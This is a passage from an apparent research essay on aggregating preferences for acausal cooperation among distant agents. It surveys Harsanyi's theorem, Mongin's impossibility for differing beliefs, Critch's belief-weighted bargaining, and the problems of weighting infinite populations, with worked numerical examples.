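The proof follows the ticket example from the bottom of the table to the top. Giving Ann the ticket is the same as tossing a coin and giving her the ticket whichever way the coin lands. Two-Stage Anonymity lets us swap Ann and Bob if the coin lands tails, which turns this into a fair toss for the ticket. Anteriority implies that the fair toss is as good as the both-or-neither lottery, and Reduction to Prospects implies that the group ranks that lottery as it would rank a 50 percent chance of a ticket for one person. In general, the group must rank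 lotteries as someone would if they had an equal chance of facing each person's prospect.

This result doesn't always lead to a sum of utilities. If the shared ranking gives priority to avoiding the worst possible result, the group gives priority to the worst-off person. If the shared ranking satisfies independence, the group maximizes total expected utility, though without completeness and continuity the utilities may have to be vectors instead of single numbers. McCarthy and colleagues show that both complaints conflict with much weaker principles than Harsanyi's. They don't refute either complaint, because Diamond can reject Two-Stage Anonymity and an ex post egalitarian can reject Anteriority.

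Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, derive a rule closer to a sum. They assume that the group can rank all certain outcomes. The group must find one lottery at least as good as another if the first has an outcome at least as good in every state of the world, or if it gives each person at least as high a chance of reaching each utility level. With at least three people and some technical conditions, the group must then maximize the expected value of a sum of increasing functions of people's utilities.

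Expected values arise even when the group starts out ranking only riskless outcomes, by a plain sum. Suppose a fair coin gives Ann 1 and Bob 2 on heads, and Ann 3 and Bob 4 on tails. The group is indifferent between this and giving Ann all 3 on heads and Bob all 7 on tails, since the total in each state is the same. Moving Bob's 7 to heads doesn't change his chances, so the group is still indifferent. Ann and Bob now have 3 and 7 on heads, which is as good as Ann alone having 10 on heads. Any lottery over the two states reduces in this way to a single number proportional to the expected total.

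The premise about states is hard to give up, but Diamond has to reject it. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the ticket with or without a toss. If it lands tails, the toss gives it to Bob instead, and giving it to Bob for certain is as good as giving it to Ann for certain. So the toss isn't better in either state, but Diamond finds it better overall. He can reply that giving Bob the ticket after a fair toss is better than giving Ann the ticket without one, but then he needs either Broome's approach or a group whose preferences depend on what might have happened.

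The functions in the sum need not be linear. If they rise more slowly at higher utility levels, the group prefers half a unit of utility each for Ann and Bob to one unit for Ann and none for Bob, and it may be more cautious on Ann's behalf than she is herself. A party to a bargain would object to that extra caution. If the parties have vNM utilities and insist on ex ante Pareto for every lottery, the group's utility function must be Harsanyi's weighted sum.

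Gustafsson and colleagues also prove a version for groups whose size can vary. One of its premises covers cases in which the only people affected are certain to exist. Suppose that Ann will exist only if a coin lands heads, and will then have a utility of 1. Bob will exist either way. The first option gives him 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and the second gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second is a better prospect for Bob and doesn't affect Ann, so it is better according to the premise. An egalitarian might choose the first because it keeps Bob level with Ann if she exists, but this seems a poor reason to give him a worse prospect. Together, the premises of this version rule out preferring the both-or-neither lottery to the coin toss, though no single premise does.

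### Parties who don't form a group

Agents who trade without contact have a different reason to accept ex ante Pareto, because it serves them. If every party expects more from one joint policy than from another, none of them wants a rule that picks the worse one. This reason doesn't directly support Pareto indifference, because nobody loses however the rule breaks a tie. But *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* shows how to derive Pareto indifference from the principle that the group prefers whatever everyone prefers. Suppose that everyone is indifferent between *A* and *B*, and everyone prefers *C* to *D*. If we mix *A* with a tiny chance of *C*, and *B* with the same chance of *D*, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the group does too. As the chance shrinks to zero, continuity prevents the group from strictly preferring *B*. The same argument with *A* and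 *B* swapped prevents it from strictly preferring *A*.

Myerson's complaint therefore has little force for these agents. A party who dislikes inequality can include that dislike in her own utility function, and the others have no reason to accept a rule that penalizes inequality further and leaves them worse off.

The case for group independence is much weaker. The same forum post defends the vNM axioms as requirements on any rational agent, which makes sense there because a single AI is supposed to act for everyone. Distant traders don't form a single agent, and each can have coherent preferences even if their compromise doesn't look like one coherent person's choice. Bob wants the coin toss because he gets nothing if the ticket goes to Ann, and he may refuse to take part without it. A bargaining rule that gives him a chance for this reason violates group independence, as the Nash solution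 does, but neither party has made a mistake.

Dynamic consistency doesn't require group independence either. In the example with health and money, each person would expect to lose half a unit if the group recalculated the product after the toss, so they have a reason to keep to their plan. Updateless agents would keep to it anyway.

One argument for something like independence still holds, but it is based on efficiency instead of coherence. As the circle example showed, parties waste some gains if they use different weights in different situations. So if the set of possible plans is convex, a Pareto-optimal plan must maximize the same weighted sum in every situation that has a positive probability. In the health example, the weights are equal. After person 1 wins, the plan gives a total of 12 + 2 = 14, while giving both units of money to person 2 would total 13. We can therefore justify the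 plan by the unweighted sum, without recording what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

Fixed weights are useful to agents who can't observe one another, because each agent only needs to carry out her own part of the plan. If they followed Epstein and Segal's updated product, each would need to know how everyone fares in situations she will never see. The parties can choose the weights by a rule that violates independence, and then act within their plan as if the group satisfied it. Harsanyi's axiom also constrains how the group would rank lotteries if the parties' resources or options were different, and the argument from efficiency gives them no reason to accept that constraint.

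### Tossing a coin in every universe

The options tie under fixed weights, so the weights don't determine who gets the health or the ticket. A coin toss can decide, and if very many agents each toss a coin, the overall result is close to an equal division. Suppose a million agents in separate universes each have one indivisible good, which they can use for either of two value systems. If they all choose the first, it gets a million goods and the second gets none. If each tosses her own coin, each value system gets about 500,000, usually give or take a thousand, so the second has more than a mere chance of getting something.

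At this scale, equal chances in each universe lead to nearly equal totals, so the two complaints almost coincide. With coin tosses for single goods, the gap between the two value systems' totals is usually below 2,000 goods, or 0.4 percent of what each receives. If every universe instead had a both-or-neither lottery, the totals would be exactly equal.

If the parties' values are linear, the plain sum is a million however they divide the goods, and only their participation constraints give a reason to prefer the coins. If each party's utility is the square root of the number of goods it gets, the sum itself is a reason to prefer them, even without any special concern for fairness. Giving everything to one party yields 1,000, while an even split yields about 707 for each, or 1,414 in total.

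The tosses must be independent, though. If every agent decided by checking whether the billionth digit of π is even, they would all get the same answer and one party would receive everything. Before anyone has calculated the digit, each party might consider its chances even. With linear values, both would be indifferent between this method and separate coins. With square-root values, each party's expected value would be 500 with the common digit and 707 with separate coins, so separate coins are better by ex ante Pareto. A common digit would help agents who need to make the same choice, such as the two who had to choose the same plan without a shared coin, provided they thought of the same digit.

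Harsanyi's comparison with nature's lottery works well here. Instead of tossing a coin, an agent can use any local accident that is unrelated to anyone's values and splits evenly across universes, such as whether the last digit of a certain measurement is odd. The parties care about the totals, so nobody has to decide when to start counting past luck.

The averaging doesn't help individuals in the same way. If the good is a medicine and two patients in each universe need it, a million patients go without whether or not the agents toss coins. A patient who loses the toss gains nothing because someone like her won elsewhere. A party who thinks each patient should have a fair chance can count the lack of one as a loss in her own utility function, and the others can then take it into account like anything else she values.

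## Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, but people disagree about whether a war will break out, and distant agents may disagree about what kinds of agents exist. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to such cases. In his framework, an agent chooses between acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. If her preferences satisfy his axioms, she ranks acts by expected utility, using her own probabilities for the states. Two agents can therefore differ in both beliefs and tastes, and sometimes they agree on an act only because these differences cancel out.

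### A unanimous preference for a duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to having no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each therefore prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If each puts his own chance at 85 percent, he expects a utility of 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel. Both then prefer the duel, so ex ante Pareto requires the group to prefer it too.

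But the two utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so a group that weights the gentlemen equally must oppose the duel, whatever it believes about their marksmanship. If the first gentleman has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of *k*, the weighted sum is 1 − 5*k* when the first wins and *k* − 5 when the second wins. Neither sum is positive if *k* is between 1/5 and 5. So a group with a single belief can favour the duel only if one gentleman counts more than five times as much as the other.

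Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, argues that a social observer should give no weight to agreement reached for conflicting reasons. He describes a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their old way of life, which they would welcome. The others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact, which is what they want. Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons for her ranking, and that the citizens' reasons conflict.

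### One belief, one utility function and one dictator

The duel is an instance of a general problem that Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser identified in 1979. Mongin proved in 1995 that it arises in Savage's theory. His *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* presents a version that is easiest to state for two people. Suppose Alice and Bob have different beliefs, and neither one's utility function is a rescaled or reversed version of the other's. The group has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. If it satisfies semi-strong Pareto, it must copy both the beliefs and the utility function of one person, called the dictator. Pareto indifference alone also allows the group to reverse the dictator's preferences. The group cannot satisfy strong Pareto, because copying one person violates it.

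Suppose the outcome of an act in each state is a lottery. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to whole acts, so the group must maximize a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, with weights *a* and *b*. Suppose also that Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. The outcome in rain then contributes 0.9*au*A + 0.1*bu*B to the sum, and the outcome in dry weather contributes 0.1*au*A + 0.9*bu*B. A group with one utility function has to trade off Alice's utility against Bob's at the same rate in both states. But Alice's utility counts 9*a*/*b* times as much as Bob's in rain and *a*/(9*b*) times as much in dry weather. These rates match only if Alice or Bob has zero weight.

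In larger groups, the result depends on how diverse the members are. If no member's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, semi-strong Pareto requires the group to adopt one member's beliefs. If no member's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', the group has to adopt one member's utility function. If both conditions hold, the group has to adopt the beliefs and utility function of the same member.

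Letting people be unsure of their own probabilities does not help much. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers agents who regard many probability distributions as possible but find some more plausible than others, and the group may do the same. He proves that, if members' tastes are diverse enough, a group that satisfies semi-strong Pareto can give everyone a positive weight only if they all find some distribution most plausible. If Alice finds a 50 percent chance of rain most plausible and Bob finds 51 percent most plausible, such a group has to ignore one of them, even if each regards the other's figure as almost as good.

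### Unanimity about agreed odds

Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by weakening the Pareto condition. Their version covers only acts for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. If all members are indifferent between two such acts, so is the group. The condition holds if and only if the group's utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities. The two combinations can use different weights, and ruling out negative weights requires stronger conditions.

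Harsanyi's theorem gives the first half of this result, since it requires only agreed odds. The second half is more surprising, because the condition doesn't cover disputed events. Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of one half. All members are then indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting it if it doesn't, so the group is too, and it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues assume that events can be divided arbitrarily finely, and use this to show that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of the members' probabilities for it. With equal weights, the group gives each gentleman a 50 percent chance of winning and opposes the duel.

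Averaging beliefs also has problems. Mongin gives an example with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Alice draws a ball, looks at it in private and puts it back, and then Bob does the same. Each then estimates the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. If both drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black, so both answer 10 percent. The average is also 10 percent, although they did draw an even number, and an observer who knows the set-up can work this out from their answers. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, point out that the restricted Pareto condition doesn't protect against such cases, because Alice and Bob agree on the probability.

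Averaging also works badly when the parties learn new information. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, changes the duel so that the second gentleman doesn't mind dying. The average of the two men's utilities is 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second wins. The first man wins only if he is stronger, to which the two men assign an average probability of 0.5. Otherwise the second wins, either because he is stronger (average probability 0.1) or because he has a better weapon (0.4).

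Now everyone learns that the second man has no better weapon. If the group updates its own probabilities by Bayes' rule, the first man's chance rises to 83 percent and the duel is worth about 0.08, so the group favours it. If each man updates first and the group then averages their probabilities, his chance is only 72 percent and the duel is worth −0.19, so the group opposes it. The decision therefore depends on whether the group averages the probabilities before or after the news.

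Dietrich recommends geometric averages, which avoid this problem. For each state, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1 across all states. He proves that a group must combine beliefs in this way, and utilities linearly, if there are at least three states and the group updates by Bayes' rule, has preferences that vary continuously with its members' preferences, and respects unanimity at least when all members have the same beliefs.

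Pivato and Tchouante think a single theorem should not settle both the group's beliefs and its utility function, because choosing beliefs is a problem about evidence and choosing a utility function is a problem of ethics. They use events on whose probabilities even people with very different beliefs nearly agree. Two people may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but both will give a probability of about one tenth to each possible digit in its sixth decimal place, and they will agree even more closely about later decimals. If the group has to respect unanimity only in the limit of such sequences of events, its beliefs can be anything, but its utility function must still be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

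### A compromise that settles bets

Distant traders have less reason to weaken ex ante Pareto, because it benefits each of them according to her own beliefs, whatever the others believe. To keep it in full, they have to give up the idea that the group has a single set of beliefs.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what this involves for a machine that two people build to act for both of them. If they can choose between plans at random, a Pareto-optimal plan again maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, but each person's expected utility now uses that person's own probabilities. We can split the sum according to what the machine might observe. If *w*A and *w*B are the weights and *P*A(*o*) and *P*B(*o*) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to observation *o*, the part of the sum that depends on the machine's action after *o* is

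*w*A*P*A(*o*) × (Alice's expected utility given *o*) + *w*B*P*B(*o*) × (Bob's expected utility given *o*).

After each observation, the machine should multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to the observation. It should also use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for them.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake and 20 to half a cake. If the initial weights are 0.5 each and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob.

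| Robot's choice if the cake looks red | Alice's part | Bob's part | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.45 × 30 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Half each | 0.45 × 20 | 0.05 × 20 | 10 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 0.05 × 30 | 1.5 |

Under the bet, Alice gets the cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Before the robot looks, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, whereas sharing the cake would give each of them 20. If the robot kept the weights fixed at 0.5, it would always cut the cake in half. Critch shows that any other fixed weights are also worse than the bet for at least one of them, even if the robot uses the colour to break ties. Averaging their beliefs with equal weights would also lead to equal shares, because each colour would then have a probability of one half.

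A difference in beliefs doesn't always lead to a bet. If Alice gave red a probability of 0.6 and Bob gave it 0.4, a red cake would make Alice's weight only 1.5 times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake beats sharing it only if her weight is at least twice his, so they would share. Both would also prefer sharing in advance, because the bet would give each an expected utility of only 18.

When the parties share all their beliefs, each observation multiplies both weights by the same number, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights. The earlier argument for using the same weights in every situation relied on shared beliefs. When beliefs differ, the weights can change drastically. If Alice and Bob also gave a second, independent event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and both events happen, Alice's weight is 81 times Bob's. After five such events it is 59,049 times his. Someone who is confident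 and repeatedly wrong ends up with almost no influence, although he expected to benefit when he agreed to the arrangement.

Mongin considers a similar way to avoid the impossibility in his theorem, which is to let the group's utility function vary with the state, as it does when Alice's utility gets more weight if the cake is red. He finds this unsatisfactory because many different probabilities then fit the group's preferences equally well, and a group without definite beliefs is hardly Bayesian. This is a fair objection if the group is a planner who is supposed to be a rational agent. It matters less for traders, who need a plan but don't need collective beliefs.

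The duel is a more serious objection. Each gentleman expects 0.1 from it, so under Critch's rule they should fight if the only alternative is to call it off. At least one of the men must be overestimating his chances, and a government would have good reason to stop them. A party to a bargain can reply that she would rather rely on her own beliefs than have someone overrule them, but this reply is weaker if she suspects the other side knows something she doesn't.

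Critch sets this suspicion aside by assuming that the parties know each other's beliefs and, having taken the disagreement into account, no longer want to change their own. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, add that a lasting disagreement that the agent cannot mediate would be enough. People who build a robot together can talk until they reach that point, but distant agents can't. If Alice only imagines a stranger who expects green cakes, she has to ask what evidence the stranger might have. Critch suggests that she might trade some of her weight for this information, but he leaves open how the trade would work, and it seems unavailable to agents who never communicate.

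Distant agents also have to carry out the bet themselves. Once the cake turns out to be green, Alice would rather not hand it over. A robot can follow its policy, but Alice needs a reason to keep a bargain she now knows she has lost, though she would keep it if she were an updateless agent.

### Disagreement about who exists

The parties to a multiverse-wide compromise may disagree about one another. An art lover might think that most agents out there love art, while a forest lover thinks most of them love forests. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* sorts agents into types according to their values and circumstances, and lets *p*(*t*′|*t*) be the probability that an agent of type *t* gives to any other agent's being of type *t*′. Let *x*(*t*′, *t*) be the utility that each agent of type *t*′ produces for agents of type *t*. If there are *n* agents and utilities are separable,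 an agent of type *t* has an expected utility of

EU(*t*) = *x*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × the sum over all types *t*′ of *p*(*t*′|*t*)*x*(*t*′, *t*).

The first term is what she does for herself, which hardly matters when *n* is large.

Suppose all agents maximize one weighted sum of these expected utilities, with a weight of λ(*t*) for type *t*. An agent of type *t*′ can change only what her own type produces. If we collect the terms that contain it and drop the common factor *n* − 1, her part of the sum is

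the sum over all types *t* of λ(*t*)*p*(*t*′|*t*)*x*(*t*′, *t*).

An agent of type *t*′ should therefore give type *t* a weight of λ(*t*)*p*(*t*′|*t*), the shared weight of type *t* multiplied by the probability that type *t* assigns to meeting an agent of type *t*′. This is Critch's rule with "I am an agent of type *t*′" as the observation. All agents maximize the same sum, but the local weights they act on depend on their type.

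Suppose the art lovers and the forest lovers have equal shared weights, and each type thinks that three quarters of other agents are of its own type. An art lover then gives art a weight of 3/4, because that is the chance art lovers give to meeting an art lover. She gives forests a weight of 1/4, because that is the chance forest lovers give to meeting an art lover. A forest lover does the reverse. These weights are consistent with Treutlein's theorem on common weights, which rules out self-serving bias, because the theorem applies here to utilities that already include each type's beliefs. A 2:1 bias arises in much the same way in Finnveden's example with paperclips and staples, where agents expect twice as much additional cooperation from their own side as from the other.

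Under this rule, a type that is certain no forest lovers exist can expect nothing from them, and forest lovers who know this have no reason to help it. Beliefs about circumstances matter too. Suppose one party thinks any other agent has a 0.9 probability of being rich, another party thinks the probability is 0.1, and their shared weights are equal. Rich agents should then give the first party nine times as much weight as the second, and poor agents should do the reverse. If nearly all agents turn out to be poor, the second party gets most of the benefit. Nobody has to honor a lost bet in these cases, because each type already knows its own values and circumstances when it judges the compromise.

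Rarity alone doesn't cause the bias. If everyone agrees that three quarters of agents are of type 1, then *p*(*t*′|*t*) is the same for all *t*, and an agent's local weights are proportional to the shared ones. In one such example, Treutlein uses a version of the Nash solution that raises each type's gain to the power of its prior probability. The common type gains about 23 percent over acting alone, and the rare type about 55 percent.

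### How fast the gains shrink

Treutlein uses the circle example, with its square-root utilities, to show how much utility the types lose when their beliefs diverge. Each type now assigns probability *p* to its own type. If everyone is selfish, each agent produces 1 unit of utility for her own type and none for the other, so each type's expected utility is *p*.

If each type thinks both are equally common, so that *p* is 1/2, every agent chooses (0.71, 0.71). Each type then expects 0.71 instead of 0.5, a gain of 41 percent. If *p* is 3/4, the local weights of 3:1 lead each agent to choose (0.95, 0.32), which devotes a tenth of her resources to the other type's values. Each type then expects 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.79, only about 5 percent more than the 0.75 it would expect if all agents were selfish. The gain falls steeply because each type thinks potential helpers are rarer and each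 helper also does less, an effect that Stuart Armstrong had called a "double decrease".

Averaging the two types' beliefs would be worse here than making no deal. Under the averaged beliefs, both types are equally common, so with equal weights everyone should choose (0.71, 0.71). Each type would expect only 0.71 from this by its own beliefs, less than the 0.75 it expects from selfishness, so both would refuse to take part.

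The gains fall more slowly if utility is the logarithm of the resources spent. Each agent then spends a share *p* of her resources on her own type's values and the rest on the other type's. The next table applies Treutlein's formulas to three values of *p*. In the logarithmic cases, spending one unit gives a utility of 0.

| Probability each type gives to its own type | Square-root utility | Logarithmic, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic, a billion units |
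|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 3/4 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 9/10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

The percentages in different columns are hard to compare directly because they depend on where each utility scale has its zero. But we can compare how much of the gain remains as *p* rises from 1/2 to 3/4. About an eighth remains with square-root utility, and almost a third with logarithmic utility and a billion units. Even a small share of a billion units yields a lot of logarithmic utility, so agents continue to help a type that thinks they are unlikely to exist.

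Treutlein's model assumes a common prior, so all agents would have the same beliefs if they didn't know their own type. Their beliefs can still diverge, because each agent's own values are evidence about what others value. Suppose there is an even chance that 85 percent of agents love art and an even chance that 85 percent love forests. An agent who finds that she loves art has reason to favour the first possibility, and should put the chance that any other agent also loves art at about 75 percent. A forest lover with the same prior should put that chance at about 25 percent.

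Agents might also disagree for deeper reasons, such as different views about cosmology or about which minds tend to evolve. Treutlein warns that without a common prior the gains could be smaller still, or the whole analysis could fail. The formula for local weights still seems to hold, since it uses only what each type believes once it knows its own type. Choosing the shared weights is harder because the model's version of the Nash solution uses each type's prior probability as an exponent, and without a common prior the agents have no agreed value for it. The agents would also have to know one another's beliefs, because an art lover can't calculate how much weight to give forests without knowing what probability forest lovers assign to her existence.

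## Infinitely many parties

Treutlein's formula for expected utility in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* covers only finitely many agents. He admits that this is a problem, because a universe large enough for evidential cooperation is most likely infinite. Oesterheld also assumes finite numbers, and both expect that solving the puzzles of infinite ethics would leave most of their conclusions intact. Treutlein is more worried about the variety of agents, because there may be a continuum of value systems, which he thinks could create qualitatively new problems.

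Infinite populations can matter in a small universe too. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas point out in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) that someone who doesn't know what the members of a finite group want may model each member as an infinite set of possible types.

### A linear rule without a list of weights

Much of Harsanyi's theorem holds for infinite groups. Zhou (1997) proved in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems* that a group of any size satisfies Pareto indifference if and only if its utility is a linear function of its members' utilities, apart from a constant. If the group also respects the direction of unanimous preferences, the function is non-negative, meaning it never assigns a negative value to a list of utilities with no negative entries. For finite groups, this is Harsanyi's result, because a linear function of finitely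 many numbers is always a weighted sum.

Under some further conditions, the function is an integral, the continuous counterpart of a weighted sum. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, state a version for members who occupy the interval from 0 to 1. Utility functions must vary continuously along the interval, and there must be two lotteries that everyone ranks the same way. The group then satisfies semi-strong Pareto if and only if its utility is a multiple of some weighted average of the members' utilities. The weights may be unrelated to how the population is distributed, and all the weight could go to members below 0.01 or to a single member.

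McCarthy and colleagues drop the continuity and completeness axioms for both the members and the group. A profile lists every member's utility, which may be a vector instead of a single number. Pareto indifference holds if and only if some linear function of the profile represents the group's preferences. Semi-strong Pareto makes this function positive, and strong Pareto makes it strictly positive, so a change has a value above zero whenever someone gains and nobody loses.

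They also remark that in an infinite group, the weights of individuals don't determine the linear function. An individual's weight is the value the function assigns to the profile in which she gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. If the individuals are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one function multiplies their utilities by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on and adds the results. A second function adds to this sum the long-run average, which is the limit of the average utility of the first *n* individuals as *n* grows. A single individual's utility doesn't affect the long-run average, so each individual's weight is the same in both functions.

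The two rules still rank some options differently. Suppose one option gives the first individual a utility of 1 and everyone else 0, while another gives the first individual 0 and everyone else 0.8. Under the first rule, these options have values of 0.5 and 0.4. Under the second, they have values of 0.5 and 1.2.

A third rule subtracts twice the long-run average from the sum. Every individual's weight is still positive, but if everyone gets 1, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, so a group that followed this rule would turn down a benefit to all its members. Positive weights for all individuals therefore don't guarantee even semi-strong Pareto in an infinite group.

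A linear function is still additive over any finite number of parts, so if we divide the population into two groups, their contributions add up. McCarthy and colleagues also recover ordinary sums when each lottery gives only finitely many people any chance of existing. This covers a civilization that might grow to any finite size, but not a universe that already contains infinitely many agents.

Nascimento's result on groups that only roughly respect unanimity is limited to finite groups. He says his methods don't appear to extend to infinite groups, though he suspects that a version of the result holds in Zhou's setting.

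### Equal weights for everyone

Suppose that everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1 on an agreed scale, and the group wants to weight everyone equally. If each individual had a weight of one thousandth, giving one unit of utility to each of the first thousand individuals would be worth 1, and giving one to each of the first million would be worth 1,000. Giving one to everyone is at least as good as any of these, so its value would have to exceed every number. The same happens with any positive weight. Harsanyi's impartial observer has the same difficulty, since she can't have the same positive real-valued chance of being each of infinitely many people.

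The group can let the weights differ, set them all to zero or use numbers that aren't real numbers.

| Weights | Equal | Positive for each individual | Strong Pareto | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers that shrink towards zero | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Finitely additive, zero for each individual | yes | no | no | yes |
| Infinitesimal | yes | yes | yes | no |

Shrinking weights are consistent with all of Harsanyi's premises, but they are extremely unequal. Some finite group has 99 percent of the total weight, however slowly the weights shrink. For example, if individual *i* has a weight of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), the first 99 individuals have 99 percent, and the infinitely many others share the remaining 1 percent.

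Agents who can't communicate would also have to agree on who comes first. Suppose they live along an endless line, and each can keep 1 unit of utility or give 1.5 units to her neighbour on the right. If everyone gives, everyone gets 1.5. But if each agent puts herself first and halves the weight with every step away from her, she values giving her neighbour 1.5 units only as much as getting 0.75 units herself, so everyone keeps their unit.

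They could instead halve the weights with every step away from one agent, Zoe. Everyone to Zoe's left then gives their unit to the neighbour on their right, who is closer to Zoe and so has twice the weight. Zoe and everyone to her right keep their units. Zoe gets 2.5, those on her left get 1.5, and those on her right get 1, which they could have had without a compromise. This is Pareto optimal, but only Zoe has any reason to suggest it, and distant agents have no way to agree on her.

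### Weights that add up only finitely

The second option gives each individual a weight of zero but gives positive weights to some infinite sets. The set of odd-numbered individuals might have a weight of 1/2, the set of every tenth individual 1/10, and the whole population 1. Such weights are finitely additive, meaning that the weight of a union of finitely many disjoint sets is the sum of their weights. This can fail for infinitely many sets, since the individuals' weights sum to 0 but the whole population has a weight of 1.

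The group's utility is now a kind of average. It satisfies the vNM axioms and semi-strong Pareto, but it violates strong Pareto because benefiting any finite number of individuals doesn't change it.

On the endless line, such a group prefers a policy of giving to one of keeping, by 1.5 to 1. But no single agent's choice affects the average, so her contribution to the compromise is zero whatever she does. She therefore can't do her part by maximizing that contribution, as separability was supposed to allow. Instead, she has to consider what happens if everyone whose decision correlates with hers acts as she does. Oesterheld, following Nick Bostrom, calls this "class action", since her choice is evidence about infinitely many others even though its effects are finite. He leaves open whether this makes infinite ethics harder or is a step towards a solution. In this example it helps, because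 an agent has a reason to give if she expects a large enough fraction of the line to reason the same way.

Giving every individual zero weight doesn't ensure much equality. Even when each individual has zero weight, some finitely additive weights give every set of individuals a weight of 0 or 1. If we number the individuals and sort them by their last two digits, exactly one of the hundred classes has a weight of 1, and when its members agree, they decide for everyone. If we sort by the last six digits, one class in a million decides. No individual is a dictator, and the group still satisfies semi-strong Pareto.

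*Social Choice with Infinite Populations: Construction of a Rule and Impossibility Results* (1997) describes a similar problem with a rule that selects the limit of individuals' preferences. In a finite population, this rule copies the last individual's preferences. An infinite population has no last individual, but arbitrarily small groups can still impose their preferences on society.

We could rule this out by requiring the weight of each set to match its long-run frequency, but some sets have no long-run frequency. Suppose that individuals 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, 64 to 127 and so on love art, while everyone else loves forests. The share of art lovers is about two thirds at the end of each block of art lovers and one third at the end of each block of forest lovers, so it never converges. Finitely additive weights can give the art lovers any total weight from one third to two thirds and still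 match every long-run frequency that exists.

Mathematicians use the axiom of choice to prove that such weights exist for all sets of individuals at once, but the proof doesn't specify any of them. *Aggregating infinitely many probability measures* (Herzberg 2014) proves a related result about pooling the beliefs of infinitely many people. It shows that some pooling methods satisfy a weak form of anonymity and don't put a small group in charge. But a proof that suitable rules exist doesn't help strangers who have to choose the same one without talking, because a rule can't stand out as the obvious choice if nobody can describe it.

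Instead of choosing one weighting, the agents could keep a set of them. *Zhou's aggregation theorems with multiple welfare weights* (Nascimento, 2011) extends Zhou's theorems to groups that judge each option by whichever weighting in the set gives it the lowest value. Suppose the art lovers' share of the weight can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. An option that gives 1 to every art lover and 0 to every forest lover is worth 1/3, and so is an option that does the reverse. A coin toss between the two gives everyone an expected utility of 0.5, so it is worth 0.5 under every weighting. The group prefers the coin toss to either option, as Diamond did with the concert ticket, and so violates independence.

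### Infinitesimal weights

McCarthy and colleagues also give an example in which everyone has the same infinitesimal weight, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The weights still total 1, in a number system that extends the real numbers. The group's preferences satisfy independence and also strong Pareto, because a benefit to one individual now has positive value.

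The group violates continuity, although every individual satisfies it. The group prefers everyone getting 1 to only Zoe getting 1, and prefers only Zoe getting 1 to nobody getting anything. Continuity requires that some chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, be exactly as good as the middle one. But any positive chance is better than the middle outcome, because it is worth a positive real number and Zoe's unit is worth only an infinitesimal, while a zero chance is worse. The group would prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of a unit for everyone to a certain unit for each of a trillion individuals. In effect, it uses the average from the previous option and considers finite numbers of people only to break ties.

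The utilities in the example also have to stay within fixed bounds. If individual 1 gets 1, individual 2 gets 2 and so on, then for any number, all but finitely many individuals get more than that number. The value of this profile would therefore have to be infinite, which the group's scale doesn't allow.

Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, reaches a similar rule without starting from lotteries. He assumes that people who fare the same under two options don't affect the comparison, and that the group is indifferent when finitely many people swap places. It follows that when two options differ for only finitely many people, the group prefers the one that gives those people the higher total utility, with everyone counted equally. The comparison doesn't require adding up utilities over the whole infinite population.

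This covers an agent whose choice affects only a few others, but not one whose choice is evidence about infinitely many. To compare options in the second case, Pivato adds a weak continuity condition and uses sums in an extended number system. Constructing that system again requires an arbitrary choice that nobody can specify explicitly, so strangers still cannot coordinate on the comparisons that depend on it.

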